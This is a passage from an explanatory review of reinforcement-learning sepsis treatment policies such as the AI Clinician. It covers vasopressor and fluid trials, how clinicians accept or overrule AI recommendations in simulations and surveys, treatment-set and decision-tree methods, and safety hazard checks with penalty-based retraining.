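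ARISE FLUIDS rules out effects as large as some retrospective studies implied, at least from a general shift towards vasopressors. The AI Clinician's score would have meant a fall in mortality from about 17% to 2%, a relative risk of roughly 0.1. The lowest relative risk compatible with ARISE FLUIDS is 0.85.

The clearest difference was in pulmonary oedema, which was much less common in patients given less fluid. Peake and colleagues caution that staff knew which treatment each patient had received and may have looked for or reported the complication more readily in the fluids group.

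Patients in the vasopressor group also came off vasopressors sooner (after a median of 22 hours instead of 30) and left intensive care sooner (59 hours instead of 69). One clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, which collects short assessments of new studies, notes that several such outcomes favoured early vasopressors and asks whether the trial addressed the right question, while another considers the debate over. Peake and colleagues regard the two durations as describing how care was delivered, since the strategy itself affected them. More patients in the vasopressor group went to intensive care, probably including some less ill ones who could leave quickly. As with steroids, rewarding a policy for the quicker response would have favoured a strategy that did not improve survival.

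The AI Clinician learned from patients already in intensive care and recommended vasopressors for many whose doctors gave none. The ARISE FLUIDS trial excluded patients with normal blood pressure. Doctors also kept out many eligible patients, and 1,000 of the 2,080 took part. Justin Morgenstern's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026), an appraisal for emergency physicians, notes that the main reasons for leaving patients out were that they clearly needed fluid or had heart or kidney disease that limited how much they could have. The result therefore applies to patients whose doctors were uncertain about fluid. A policy that runs on every patient in a unit also advises on patients whose doctors are certain about fluid, and a bad recommendation could do the most harm to them.

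Morgenstern finds the result unsurprising because two earlier trials of fluid restriction, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, also found no difference in survival. CLASSIC enrolled patients later, when they had already received more fluid. Together, the three trials make it unlikely that giving everyone less fluid saves many lives.

### Averages and individual patients

Peake and colleagues examined whether the effect of early vasopressors varied by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection and earlier fluid volume. The largest effect was a gain of 2.6 days in the less severely ill (interval from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 6.3). Patients with lactate of 3 mmol/l or more lost 2.0 days (from a loss of 6.9 to a gain of 1.6). All the subgroup intervals included zero.

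These comparisons split patients on one variable at a time, whereas a learned policy combines dozens. The trial also let clinicians decide whether and how to test for fluid responsiveness, so the subgroups do not show whether responsiveness matters.

Even when such differences exist, a policy that uses them may reduce mortality only slightly. Suppose two equally large groups of patients do better under different strategies, with 13% dying under the better strategy and 17% under the other. Mortality is 15% if everyone gets the same strategy, 13% if a policy always chooses correctly, and 14.2% if it chooses correctly for 70% of patients. A trial would need about 9,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the perfect policy's advantage over a fixed strategy, and about 61,000 for the imperfect policy's.

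Completed trials could provide a cheaper test. In VASSPR, a computer assigned each patient to either strategy with a probability of one half, regardless of how ill the patient was, so there would be no confounding by indication. Researchers could take a rule that chooses between the two thresholds from a patient's measurements at enrolment and evaluate it with importance sampling. Patients whose assigned strategy matched the rule's choice would have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the others would have a weight of zero. The effective sample size would be about 1,980, half of the trial, and with mortality near 33% the estimate would have a 95% interval of about 2 percentage points either way. Peltan and colleagues plan to share de-identified data with other researchers on request.

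This works only for the decision that the trial randomised. It would not fully test an hourly rule such as OVISS, because VASSPR did not randomise the drug again each hour. It also cannot evaluate any dose or combination that neither strategy included. It measures how well patients did when the hospital encouraged a strategy, even though doctors sometimes did not follow it.

### A trial of a policy

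A full test of a learned policy requires a trial in which some patients' clinicians receive its advice. It makes sense to run the trial within the electronic record, which already holds the data the policy needs. CASPER, a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, is testing this method with a simple rule. According to the registry summary *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, decision support within the hospital's Epic record randomises patients in a medical intensive care unit to early or standard vasopressin, with a planned enrolment of 300.

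CASPER's primary aim is to test whether the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. It will also measure how often that dose falls within the range for the patient's group and how often clinicians follow the system. These are sensible first questions, because a trial cannot compare two strategies if both groups receive the same treatment. With 150 patients per group and mortality of about a third, the confidence interval for the difference in mortality would extend more than 10 percentage points either way, so the pilot is too small to establish whether early vasopressin works.

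A trial of a learned vasopressin rule could use similar software:

1. The record identifies a patient from the vasopressor order and the reason the doctor enters for it, as in VASSPR.
2. The software calculates the rule's recommendation every hour for every patient, without showing it.
3. When the rule first recommends vasopressin for a patient who is not receiving it, the software randomises the patient.
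4. Clinicians of patients in one group see the recommendation. A second group gets an order with a fixed threshold, and a third gets usual care.
5. Clinicians accept or decline, and the record stores their decision and the treatment they give.
6. Researchers compare deaths among all randomised patients by group, whether or not clinicians followed the advice.

Randomising at the moment of disagreement leaves out patients for whom the rule would change nothing, who would dilute the result. The fixed-threshold group is there because learned advice can be almost the same for everyone. If the rule beat usual care but did no better than a fixed threshold, hospitals could use the threshold instead of the software.

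Analysing patients by assigned group preserves the balance that randomisation creates, but low adherence then increases the number of patients needed. If a rule lowered mortality from 33% to 29% when clinicians always followed it, a two-group trial would need about 4,200 patients. If they followed it half the time and the effect halved, the trial would need about 17,000. Researchers cannot avoid this by comparing only the patients whose clinicians accepted the advice, because that would reintroduce confounding by indication.

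Another drawback of randomising individual patients is that the same doctors treat patients in every group. A doctor who repeatedly sees advice to start vasopressin early may begin to do so for patients whose recommendations stay hidden. Switching whole hospitals month by month, as VASSPR did, keeps the groups apart at any one time, although habits may carry over into the next month. Some patients also keep an assignment from an earlier month, so the software has to track each patient's assignment after the hospital switches.

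The policy should stay fixed during the trial, or the result will be an average over several versions. The researchers also need to list possible harms in advance, including those not counted in the reward. VASSPR tracked poor blood flow to the gut and fingers, heart rhythm disturbances, cardiac arrest and very low blood sodium. An independent board reviewed safety every six months.

VASSPR could enrol patients without individual consent because an ethics board judged the added risk minimal. Both strategies were within usual practice, the treating doctors kept the final decision, and the study used only routine data. Shock also leaves little time to seek consent. Waiving consent could be justified on much the same grounds in a trial of a policy limited to treatments that clinicians commonly give. It would be harder to justify for a policy that recommends vasopressors for patients with normal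 blood pressure, because that advice departs from usual care.

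## Studies of what makes clinicians accept or reject a recommendation

A trial of a learned policy tests the policy together with the clinicians who decide whether to follow it. The effect on patients depends on whether those clinicians follow its good recommendations and catch its mistakes. Researchers have studied these decisions in experiments with simulated patients and past cases, and have asked clinicians in interviews and surveys what they would need before relying on such a system. The answers often differ from how clinicians behaved in the experiments.

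### Unsafe advice in a simulated unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice a dangerous recommendation. They recruited 38 intensive care doctors, about half with five or more years of experience. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite in London. The patient was a mannequin, which the doctors could examine. They could also read a bedside chart and a monitor, and question a nurse, played by a researcher. The doctors chose rates of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. They also stated whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

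The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a real system. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which gave far too much or too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose of a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. The doctors believed that the system had done well on past records but had not yet been tested prospectively.

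| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid rate | 80 ml per hour | 40 ml per hour |
| Average change in the doctor's norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. Festor and colleagues also report a higher figure for the share stopped, 92%, which includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior opinion and assumes that the senior doctor would have rejected the advice. Junior doctors asked for help much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so such a tool is probably safer for them when a senior colleague is available.

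In one of the two unsafe cases each doctor saw, the nurse then tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice, following a script. Only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds.

One recommendation in three was unsafe in the simulation, far more than any hospital would accept. If only 1% were unsafe and doctors reacted as they did in the experiment, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. "Safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, so a doctor who stopped a safe recommendation may have preferred another reasonable dose. But if the policy were better than usual care, stopping the safe recommendations would remove more than a quarter of its benefit.

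Real mistakes would also be harder to spot than the unsafe doses in the study. An independent panel of specialists had checked that most clinicians would consider those doses inappropriate. The doctors also had no time pressure and had chosen their own dose before they saw the advice.

Doctors do much worse when a recommendation is wrong but plausible. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most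 experienced.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports a similar effect on treatment. Physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and they judged the drug more effective in those patients. Their attitudes to AI and their opinion of the system's reliability made no difference. A wrong classification can distort both the dose doctors choose and what they learn from their own patients.

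### Explanations and prescribed doses

Developers often propose explanations as a protection against bad advice, because a doctor who can see the reasons may notice that they are wrong. Every recommendation in the simulation came with four explanations:

- a plain-language statement of how much higher the value of the recommended treatment was than that of the alternatives;
- the predicted change in short-term mortality;
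- the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation;
- the three past cases that had influenced the system most.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. They also did not look more at the patient, the monitor or the chart to find out what was wrong.

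The doctors' own ratings did not accurately reflect which explanations they had used. They rated the past cases least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave them the most attention relative to their size on the screen.

Doctors in the simulation always had explanations, so it cannot show how they would have decided without them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had already compared decisions with and without explanations, using real advice from the AI Clinician. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for patients from MIMIC-III, spending about 80 seconds on each. Some cases showed only the patient's data. Others added the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation,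 or the recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw different versions of the same case, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the prescribed dose.

| Added information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in norepinephrine (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
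| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the shifts with AI advice were statistically significant. The measure counts increases and decreases alike, so part of each shift comes from ordinary differences between groups of doctors. The explanation did not increase the effect of the recommendation, and doctors who rated explanations as more useful did not follow explained advice more closely.

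One reason may be the kind of explanation used. The AI Clinician had assigned each patient to a group of similar patients, and the explanation listed the five measurements in which the patient was most typical of that group. This shows why the patient belongs to the group but not why the recommended dose would help the group. Several doctors also found the listed measurements physiologically implausible.

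Advice also made doctors' prescriptions vary more when the recommended dose was higher than their usual choice, and less when it was lower. Since the AI Clinician tends to recommend more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors give, it might make vasopressor doses more varied and fluid doses more uniform.

*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* is a 2024 simulation study in which 47 critical care physicians used a system that predicts bacteria in the blood. The design of the interface did not affect how often the physicians agreed with the prediction, and showing them the measurements behind it reduced their trust. Developers don't usually expect an explanation to lower trust, but this could be a good result if the physicians had seen a real weakness.

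### Ignoring, negotiating and trusting

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians from a US academic hospital system, 15 of them senior physicians, to think aloud while using its advice to treat four patients from the same database on screen. The researchers chose moments when the recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done.

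Participants received no advice for the first patient. For the second, they received a recommendation in words, and for the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had determined the patient's group. For the fourth, they saw a chart of five possible treatments ranked by estimated value, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients. For both the fluid and the vasopressor, participants decided only whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

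The clinicians' decisions fully matched the recommendation 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% of the time when they did not. Chance could easily account for this gap, since there were only 72 decisions with the recommendation shown and 24 without. The recordings were more informative, and the researchers used them to sort participants into four patterns.

| Pattern | Participants | How they used the advice |
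|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took up some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it fully when unsure and otherwise not at all |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

The advice had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. In 12, participants changed their decision to match it completely, and in the other 15 they adopted part of it. About 30 decisions matched the recommendation, but in most of these the clinicians had reached the same choice mainly on their own, so agreement is a poor measure of influence. Retrospective studies that report concordance, and the IntelliLung protocol, which uses it as the main outcome, cannot separate agreement from influence.

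Clinicians negotiated in several ways. One agreed with the AI Clinician's vasopressor recommendation but added fluid because the patient had received none. Another accepted both drugs but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. On a seven-point scale, negotiators rated usefulness at 4.6 on average and the others at 2.8. Seniority did not predict which pattern a clinician followed, and both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians.

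In a 2026 study of sepsis decisions, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians very often agreed or disagreed with AI information. When they agreed, the information most often confirmed an assessment or plan they already had. Less often, a clinician without a plan adopted the one the system proposed.

Clinicians who negotiate with a recommendation may improve it or make it worse. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex sepsis decisions. In an evaluation on the records of 6,928 patients, the system that made the recommendations had improved on the original clinicians' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. Physicians who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if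 they had always followed the advice.

Physicians who received less prescriptive advice, meant to leave more room for their own reasoning, did worse, at 42.9%. Physicians may find a plain recommendation easier to challenge. The 31.8% is the result they would have had by always following the advice, so the comparison shows that physicians could overcome poor advice but not that poor advice helped them. The comparison also depends on the researchers' judgement of which treatment was best, in a field where the right treatment is often unknown.

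### What clinicians ask for and what they do

In interviews and surveys, clinicians have described their conditions for using such a system. The main source besides the think-aloud study is Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. In 2025 they surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most from intensive care, and interviewed 11, six of whom were nurses. Participants responded to mock alerts and hypothetical cases, not to a working system. Some of the researchers also work on a trial of an AI-supported fluid recommendation, which they acknowledge could have made them favour such tools.

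Participants in the think-aloud study wanted evidence of benefit above all else. Several said they would decide whether to trust a system from its published evidence before they ever used it. The most common suggestion for producing that evidence was a randomised trial, but others proposed checking whether patients did better when clinicians accepted the advice. The 86 doctors in the dosing experiment rated trial evidence only slightly above observational evidence, at 3.33 against 3.01 on a five-point scale. Doctors in the simulation knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, but they still changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. Hospitals therefore can't count on doctors to disregard a system until there is evidence that it works.

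Sivaraman and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which clinicians want credible evidence before they follow a system, but a study can show a benefit only if they follow it. A randomised trial can still proceed at low adherence, but clinicians would keep their reasons for not following the system until the results were available.

All 57 clinicians in the survey at Emory rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an output increases their trust. In the think-aloud study, participants rated advice shown with the chart of influential measurements 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than a plain recommendation, but agreement with the advice stayed about the same. Participants always saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity may account for part of the higher rating.

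*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found the same pattern more widely. Clinicians reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use a system in 28 studies, but only 11 documented a positive change in what clinicians did.

Explanations can still affect individual decisions. One clinician in the think-aloud study rejected a recommendation because its chart gave weight to a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, and they could not see why this would favour fluid over a vasopressor. The explanation worked as it should if the reason was bad, but if the reason was good and only unfamiliar, it led the clinician to discard good advice.

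The third requirement is that advice fit what clinicians learn at the bedside. Eleven of the 24 participants said they would resolve a disagreement with the system by gathering more information, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Others pointed out that the system had no information about how ill a patient looks. Physiological evidence supports them. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, patients who responded to fluid and those who did not had almost the same routine measurements. Yet in the London simulation, doctors did not go back to the patient or the chart when they received unsafe advice. They may already have had the information they needed, and a mannequin provides less information than a patient.

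Recommendations also need to come at the right time to fit bedside practice. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, asked 153 clinicians at three US medical centres when they would start antibiotics in eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8) before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use to mark the onset of sepsis. A system that waits until then would recommend antibiotics that clinicians had already started. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey does not show how many patients without it would also have received antibiotics this early.

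Treatment policies have the same problem. The AI Clinician's training records begin up to 24 hours before sepsis onset, but only because researchers could look back from the end of the stay. Clinicians at the bedside can't know that a patient will meet a definition of sepsis in 24 hours. One alternative is to compare a system with what clinicians do. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) compared the model's alert times with the times at which staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. Among correctly identified cases, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before these orders, depending on the health system.

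Consistency from hour to hour is the requirement with the least evidence. Cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) said that trust grows through consistent performance and experience with concrete cases. Clinicians in the think-aloud study considered four-hour steps suitable for stable patients but would not commit to a riskier treatment for that long. They wanted to give a bolus and check its effect within an hour or two.

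A policy that gives advice more often has more opportunities to reverse itself. VentAI might do so, since it changed ventilator settings more often than clinicians did. These experiments don't show how clinicians react to such reversals, because the doctors made one round of decisions per patient. The AI Clinician's pilots in working units are a better setting for studying those reactions, because the same patient receives new advice over time.

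Clinicians also want to be able to overrule recommendations. In the Emory interviews, 10 of 11 preferred an alert that let them opt in to a recommendation over one that made them opt out, and a nurse practitioner said a supportive tool must allow staff to override it. Being able to overrule protects patients only if clinicians can recognise which advice is wrong. Clinicians in the experiments readily overruled advice, including safe advice, and were only partly selective. Doctors in the simulation stopped unsafe advice about three times as often as safe advice, but the radiologists often failed to overrule wrong suggestions.

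### Advice that departs from usual practice

A policy can improve on usual care only when it recommends something different, which is also when clinicians' experience is least useful for checking it. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system may give better results on average and still make some harmful recommendations, and its users cannot tell an unfamiliar good recommendation from a bad one.

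Suppose a policy departs from usual care 1,000 times. In 900 cases its advice raises the patient's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and in the other 100 it lowers it by 10 points. Compared with usual care, clinicians who always followed the advice would save 8 more patients on average, and clinicians who rejected only the harmful advice would save 18 more.

| How clinicians respond | Lives saved by good advice | Lives lost to bad advice | Net |
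|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 18 | 10 | 8 saved |
| Stop 29% of the good and 83% of the bad, as in the simulation | 12.8 | 1.7 | 11.1 saved |
| Stop 83% of both because both look unusual | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 saved |

Clinicians who can recognise bad advice get better results than the policy alone, but those who reject whatever is unfamiliar lose most of its benefit. The study could not show which would happen with a real policy, because most clinicians already considered the unsafe doses in the simulation wrong.

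The interviews suggest that unfamiliarity is a major reason clinicians reject recommendations. Eight of the 24 participants in the think-aloud study expected a system to repeat guideline advice, which is to give fluid before vasopressors. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient with normal blood pressure, one said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". Others compared its advice with their own habits, and when it resembled other clinicians' practice, they attributed it to people less skilled than themselves.

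These reactions may have been right. The AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors comes from confounded records, and VASSPR and ARISE FLUIDS, which reported in 2026, found no survival benefit from strategies that also favoured vasopressors. Refusing such advice in 2023 would probably have done patients little harm. But the clinicians could not have known this from the patient in front of them, and would have reacted the same way if the trials had found a benefit.

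Some objections concerned the form of the advice more than its direction. The AI Clinician's third fluid level was shown as 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to sprinkling water on the patient. The number was low because the levels are based on recorded doses, and patients receive little fluid in most four-hour periods. To a clinician it looked like a mistake, and clinicians will have less trust in a system's surprising advice if it seems to get simple things wrong.

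Clinicians are also less willing to rely on a system for sicker patients. In the Emory survey, 75% would trust AI for a stable ward patient but only 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Five of the interviewed clinicians discussed a case of septic shock. They saw little use for AI in the first fluid and antibiotics, which follow a protocol, but were more open to advice on later fluid, the choice of vasopressor and steroids. Five people are too few to generalise from, but their preference makes sense, since a protocol leaves little for a policy to add. Their preference also carries a risk, because the system in the 2026 experiment with 228 physicians gave its worst advice on complex cases.

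One way to gain acceptance is to adapt a system to its user. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns each clinician's preferences for ventilator settings within fixed safety limits. In replays of past cases and an expert review, its recommendations became more acceptable and needed fewer rounds of discussion. This could make the tool pleasant to use and save time, but acceptability does not show that patients do better, and the system will also learn a clinician's bad habits.

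One participant in the think-aloud study wanted a system that matched 95% of their own decisions, so that it could run overnight. Such a system would be valuable while the doctor sleeps, but it would not offer better treatment than the doctor does when awake.

Sivaraman and colleagues propose instead that developers and clinicians extract specific recommendations from a policy, such as earlier vasopressin for one type of patient, and test each separately. Clinicians could then rely on the test results rather than judge a surprising recommendation unaided. This is slow, but researchers can do the checking that clinicians can't do at the bedside. It also means giving up on a policy that tailors treatment to dozens of each patient's measurements without a trial for each pattern.

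### Sets of near-equivalent treatments

A policy often assigns similar values to several treatments, as Sivaraman and colleagues noticed when they displayed the AI Clinician's values. A single recommendation hides this, and a clinician may reject it for a treatment that the policy rated almost as highly.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) develops policies that return a set of treatments. The clinician chooses from the set, using information that the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. Deciding which treatments belong in the set is difficult because the value of a treatment assumes that the best treatment follows at every later step, whereas a clinician with a set may choose a slightly worse one each time. If the set includes every treatment whose value is within 5% of the best, and each of 18 choices gives up 5% of the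 remaining value, only about 40% (0.95¹⁸) is left at the end.

Tang and colleagues therefore value a state by the worst choice the clinician could make from the set, now and at every later step:

V(s) = minimum of Q(s, a) over the treatments a in the set for state s

The set is acceptable if, in every state,

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the value of the state under the best single policy, and ζ (zeta) is the accepted loss. With ζ = 0.05, a clinician who always picked the worst acceptable treatment would still keep at least 95% of the best value over the whole stay. The algorithm learns the values by Q-learning, but when it looks ahead to the next state, it uses the value of the worst acceptable treatment there instead of the best.

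Tang and colleagues proved that the method works when rewards are never negative and patients never return to an earlier state. The sepsis problem meets neither condition, since deaths score −100 and patients can relapse into an earlier state. On simple test problems that broke the second condition, the algorithm usually converged if ζ was small and the planning horizon was short.

They applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, using the AI Clinician's states and 25 treatments. On the advice of a critical care physician on the team, they replaced the fluid levels with more realistic ones, the highest being more than 2 litres. With ζ = 0.05, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment, most often similar volumes of fluid without a vasopressor. Two forms of off-policy evaluation estimated the value of these sets of treatments at 84 and 90 points, compared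 with about 92 for the single best policy and 73 for the clinicians. These scores have the usual weaknesses of estimates from past records.

Sicker patients had fewer options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but part of the pattern follows from the formula. If discounting is ignored, a value of 80 means 90% survival, and the 5% rule allows a fall to 76, or 88% survival. A value of 20 means 60% survival, and the rule allows a fall to 19, or 59.5%. The permitted loss in survival is therefore four times smaller for the sicker patient. Below 50% survival the value is negative and the rule no longer works, so the algorithm goes back to assuming that the single best treatment follows.

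Margins of half a point to two points of survival are also much smaller than the errors in the estimates. A treatment can therefore enter or leave the set by chance, and near-equal estimates do not prove that two treatments work equally well. In some states the method classed very high doses of both drugs as equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues think these patients may have been so ill that neither option would change the outcome. The records could also be too sparse or too confounded to distinguish the two options. Under either explanation, a clinician would learn little from a set that contains both.

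Recommending a set of treatments makes agreement more likely, because the set may include the clinician's own choice. This avoids disputes in which the policy had little to contribute, much as PROP-RL does by leaving the decision to clinicians in most states. The oracle dilemma remains when the clinician's choice is outside the set.

Tang and colleagues did not test their sets of treatments on clinicians. The closest evidence comes from the think-aloud study's chart of five ranked treatments, though that chart also included treatments of lower value. Some participants valued comparing several possible decisions. One gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few other clinicians had done so. Another distrusted the chart because it showed other clinicians' choices, saying, "I'm highly suspect of what other people do." Choosing among treatments also takes effort, and clinicians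 in a busy unit have little to spare. Participants rated cases as about one point harder on a seven-point scale with this chart than without any advice.

### Short decision trees

Another approach, distillation, still gives a single recommendation but makes the whole policy visible by training a simple model to copy the decisions of a complicated one. *From Black Box to Bedside* (Lan, Yu and Charles, 2025) trained neural networks by Q-learning on sepsis records from MIMIC-III and distilled them into shallow decision trees. Each tree checks a few conditions in turn, such as whether lactate is above a threshold, and ends in a recommended treatment. A clinician can follow it by hand, which may also matter under rules that depend on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

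The original network's choices matched clinicians' in 23.1% of decisions. Adding a penalty for departing from the recorded treatment raised this to 90.6% without lowering the policy's estimated value. The trees matched the networks' decisions at least 99.8% of the time.

The 99.8% measures how closely the tree copies the network, not whether either gives good advice. A tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions per patient has at most 16 endpoints, so it can recommend at most 16 of the 25 usual combinations of fluid and vasopressor. If such a tree reproduces nearly every decision, the network must have been making simple distinctions. That would help hospitals, which could use the tree instead of the network, but it leaves little of the detailed personalisation that motivated the use of neural networks.

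If agreement at each step were independent, a policy with 90.6% agreement with clinicians would match the treatment of about 17% of patients at all 18 steps, so far more data would be available to evaluate it than a policy with 23.1% agreement. However, it would differ from clinicians in fewer than two decisions per patient on average, and any benefit would have to come from those decisions. An evaluator or a clinician would want to see these cases, but the tree does not mark them unless developers add the clinicians' usual choice at each endpoint.

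Reading a decision tree can expose errors that a score would not. A clinician might notice that the tree omits the source of infection, or that a branch withholds fluid from patients who have received none. Reading the tree can also show where its recommendations will be unstable. If a branch divides patients at a lactate of 4 mmol/l, a patient whose results move between 3.9 and 4.1 may get a different recommendation each time. Developers could require a larger change before the recommendation switches, which would give clinicians the consistency they want but slow the response.

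The tree gives no reason to believe that a branch is right. It recommends more vasopressor for patients with certain measurements, but the evidence for that is still the outcomes of past patients whom doctors chose to treat that way. The dosing and eye-tracking experiments give little reason to expect that visible rules alone would change how doctors respond to bad advice, although neither tested a tree. The tree's main advantage may be practical, since a short, fixed tree is easy to write into an order set and test in a trial, as VASSPR did with its two norepinephrine thresholds.

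*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) first fits a decision tree to clinicians' own choices, with a separate tree to predict when they switch treatment, and then builds candidate policies from that model. The method was applied to rheumatoid arthritis and to sepsis, the latter with the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and 25 treatments. Clinicians would recognise their own practice in such a policy and could see where the policy departs from it. The approach gives up the search for treatments that clinicians rarely use, which are also the ones that can be checked neither by clinicians nor against the records.

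## Safety checks and pilot use in working intensive care units

In experiments, doctors rejected much good advice and missed some bad advice, so developers need to find a policy's dangerous recommendations before a doctor sees them. The AI Clinician is the main example of a sepsis policy checked in this way. After publishing it in 2018, its developers at Imperial College London counted how often it recommended clearly dangerous doses and tested simulated advice on doctors. They also registered two studies in working intensive care units, XP1 and XP2.

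### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies a safety engineering method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which uses the hazards of a whole system to derive requirements that the learned component must meet. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes the wider project, which aims to help establish general requirements for such systems.

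Expert clinicians defined four situations in which a dose is very probably too low or too high. The team used these to define safety because experts disagree on the right dose in sepsis, so it could not use closeness to a correct dose. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The team looked for these situations in 984,269 data points from patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III.

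| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose counted as unsafe | Data points with this condition | Share in which clinicians gave the unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mm Hg | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
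| C | Arterial pressure of 55 or less, venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | Arterial pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician recommended the unsafe dose less often than clinicians gave it in situations A, B and D. In situation C, chance could explain the difference. The statistical test treated every data point as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

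The high rates for clinicians raise doubts about the labels. Doctors are unlikely to have overlooked very low blood pressure in more than half of the cases. Festor and colleagues trained a model to find out which patients received "unsafe" care, and those in situation A tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate. Doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the others were probably dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team had tried to exclude such patients. In situation B, doctors may have raised the pressure deliberately, for example to protect the brain after a haemorrhage.

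### Retraining with penalties

The team then retrained the policy with an extra penalty of 30 points, a value found by trial and error, for every decision that met one of the four definitions of an unsafe decision. On the AI Clinician's original scale of −100 to +100, 30 points equal 15 percentage points of survival. Seven unsafe decisions in one stay would add 210 points of penalties, more than the 200-point difference between survival and death.

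| | Unsafe decisions | Reduction compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.2% of data points) | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 12% |

The clinicians' decisions in the four situations add up to 22,489, so the total reported for them may be 1,000 too low. Using 22,489, the reductions would be 11% and 16%.

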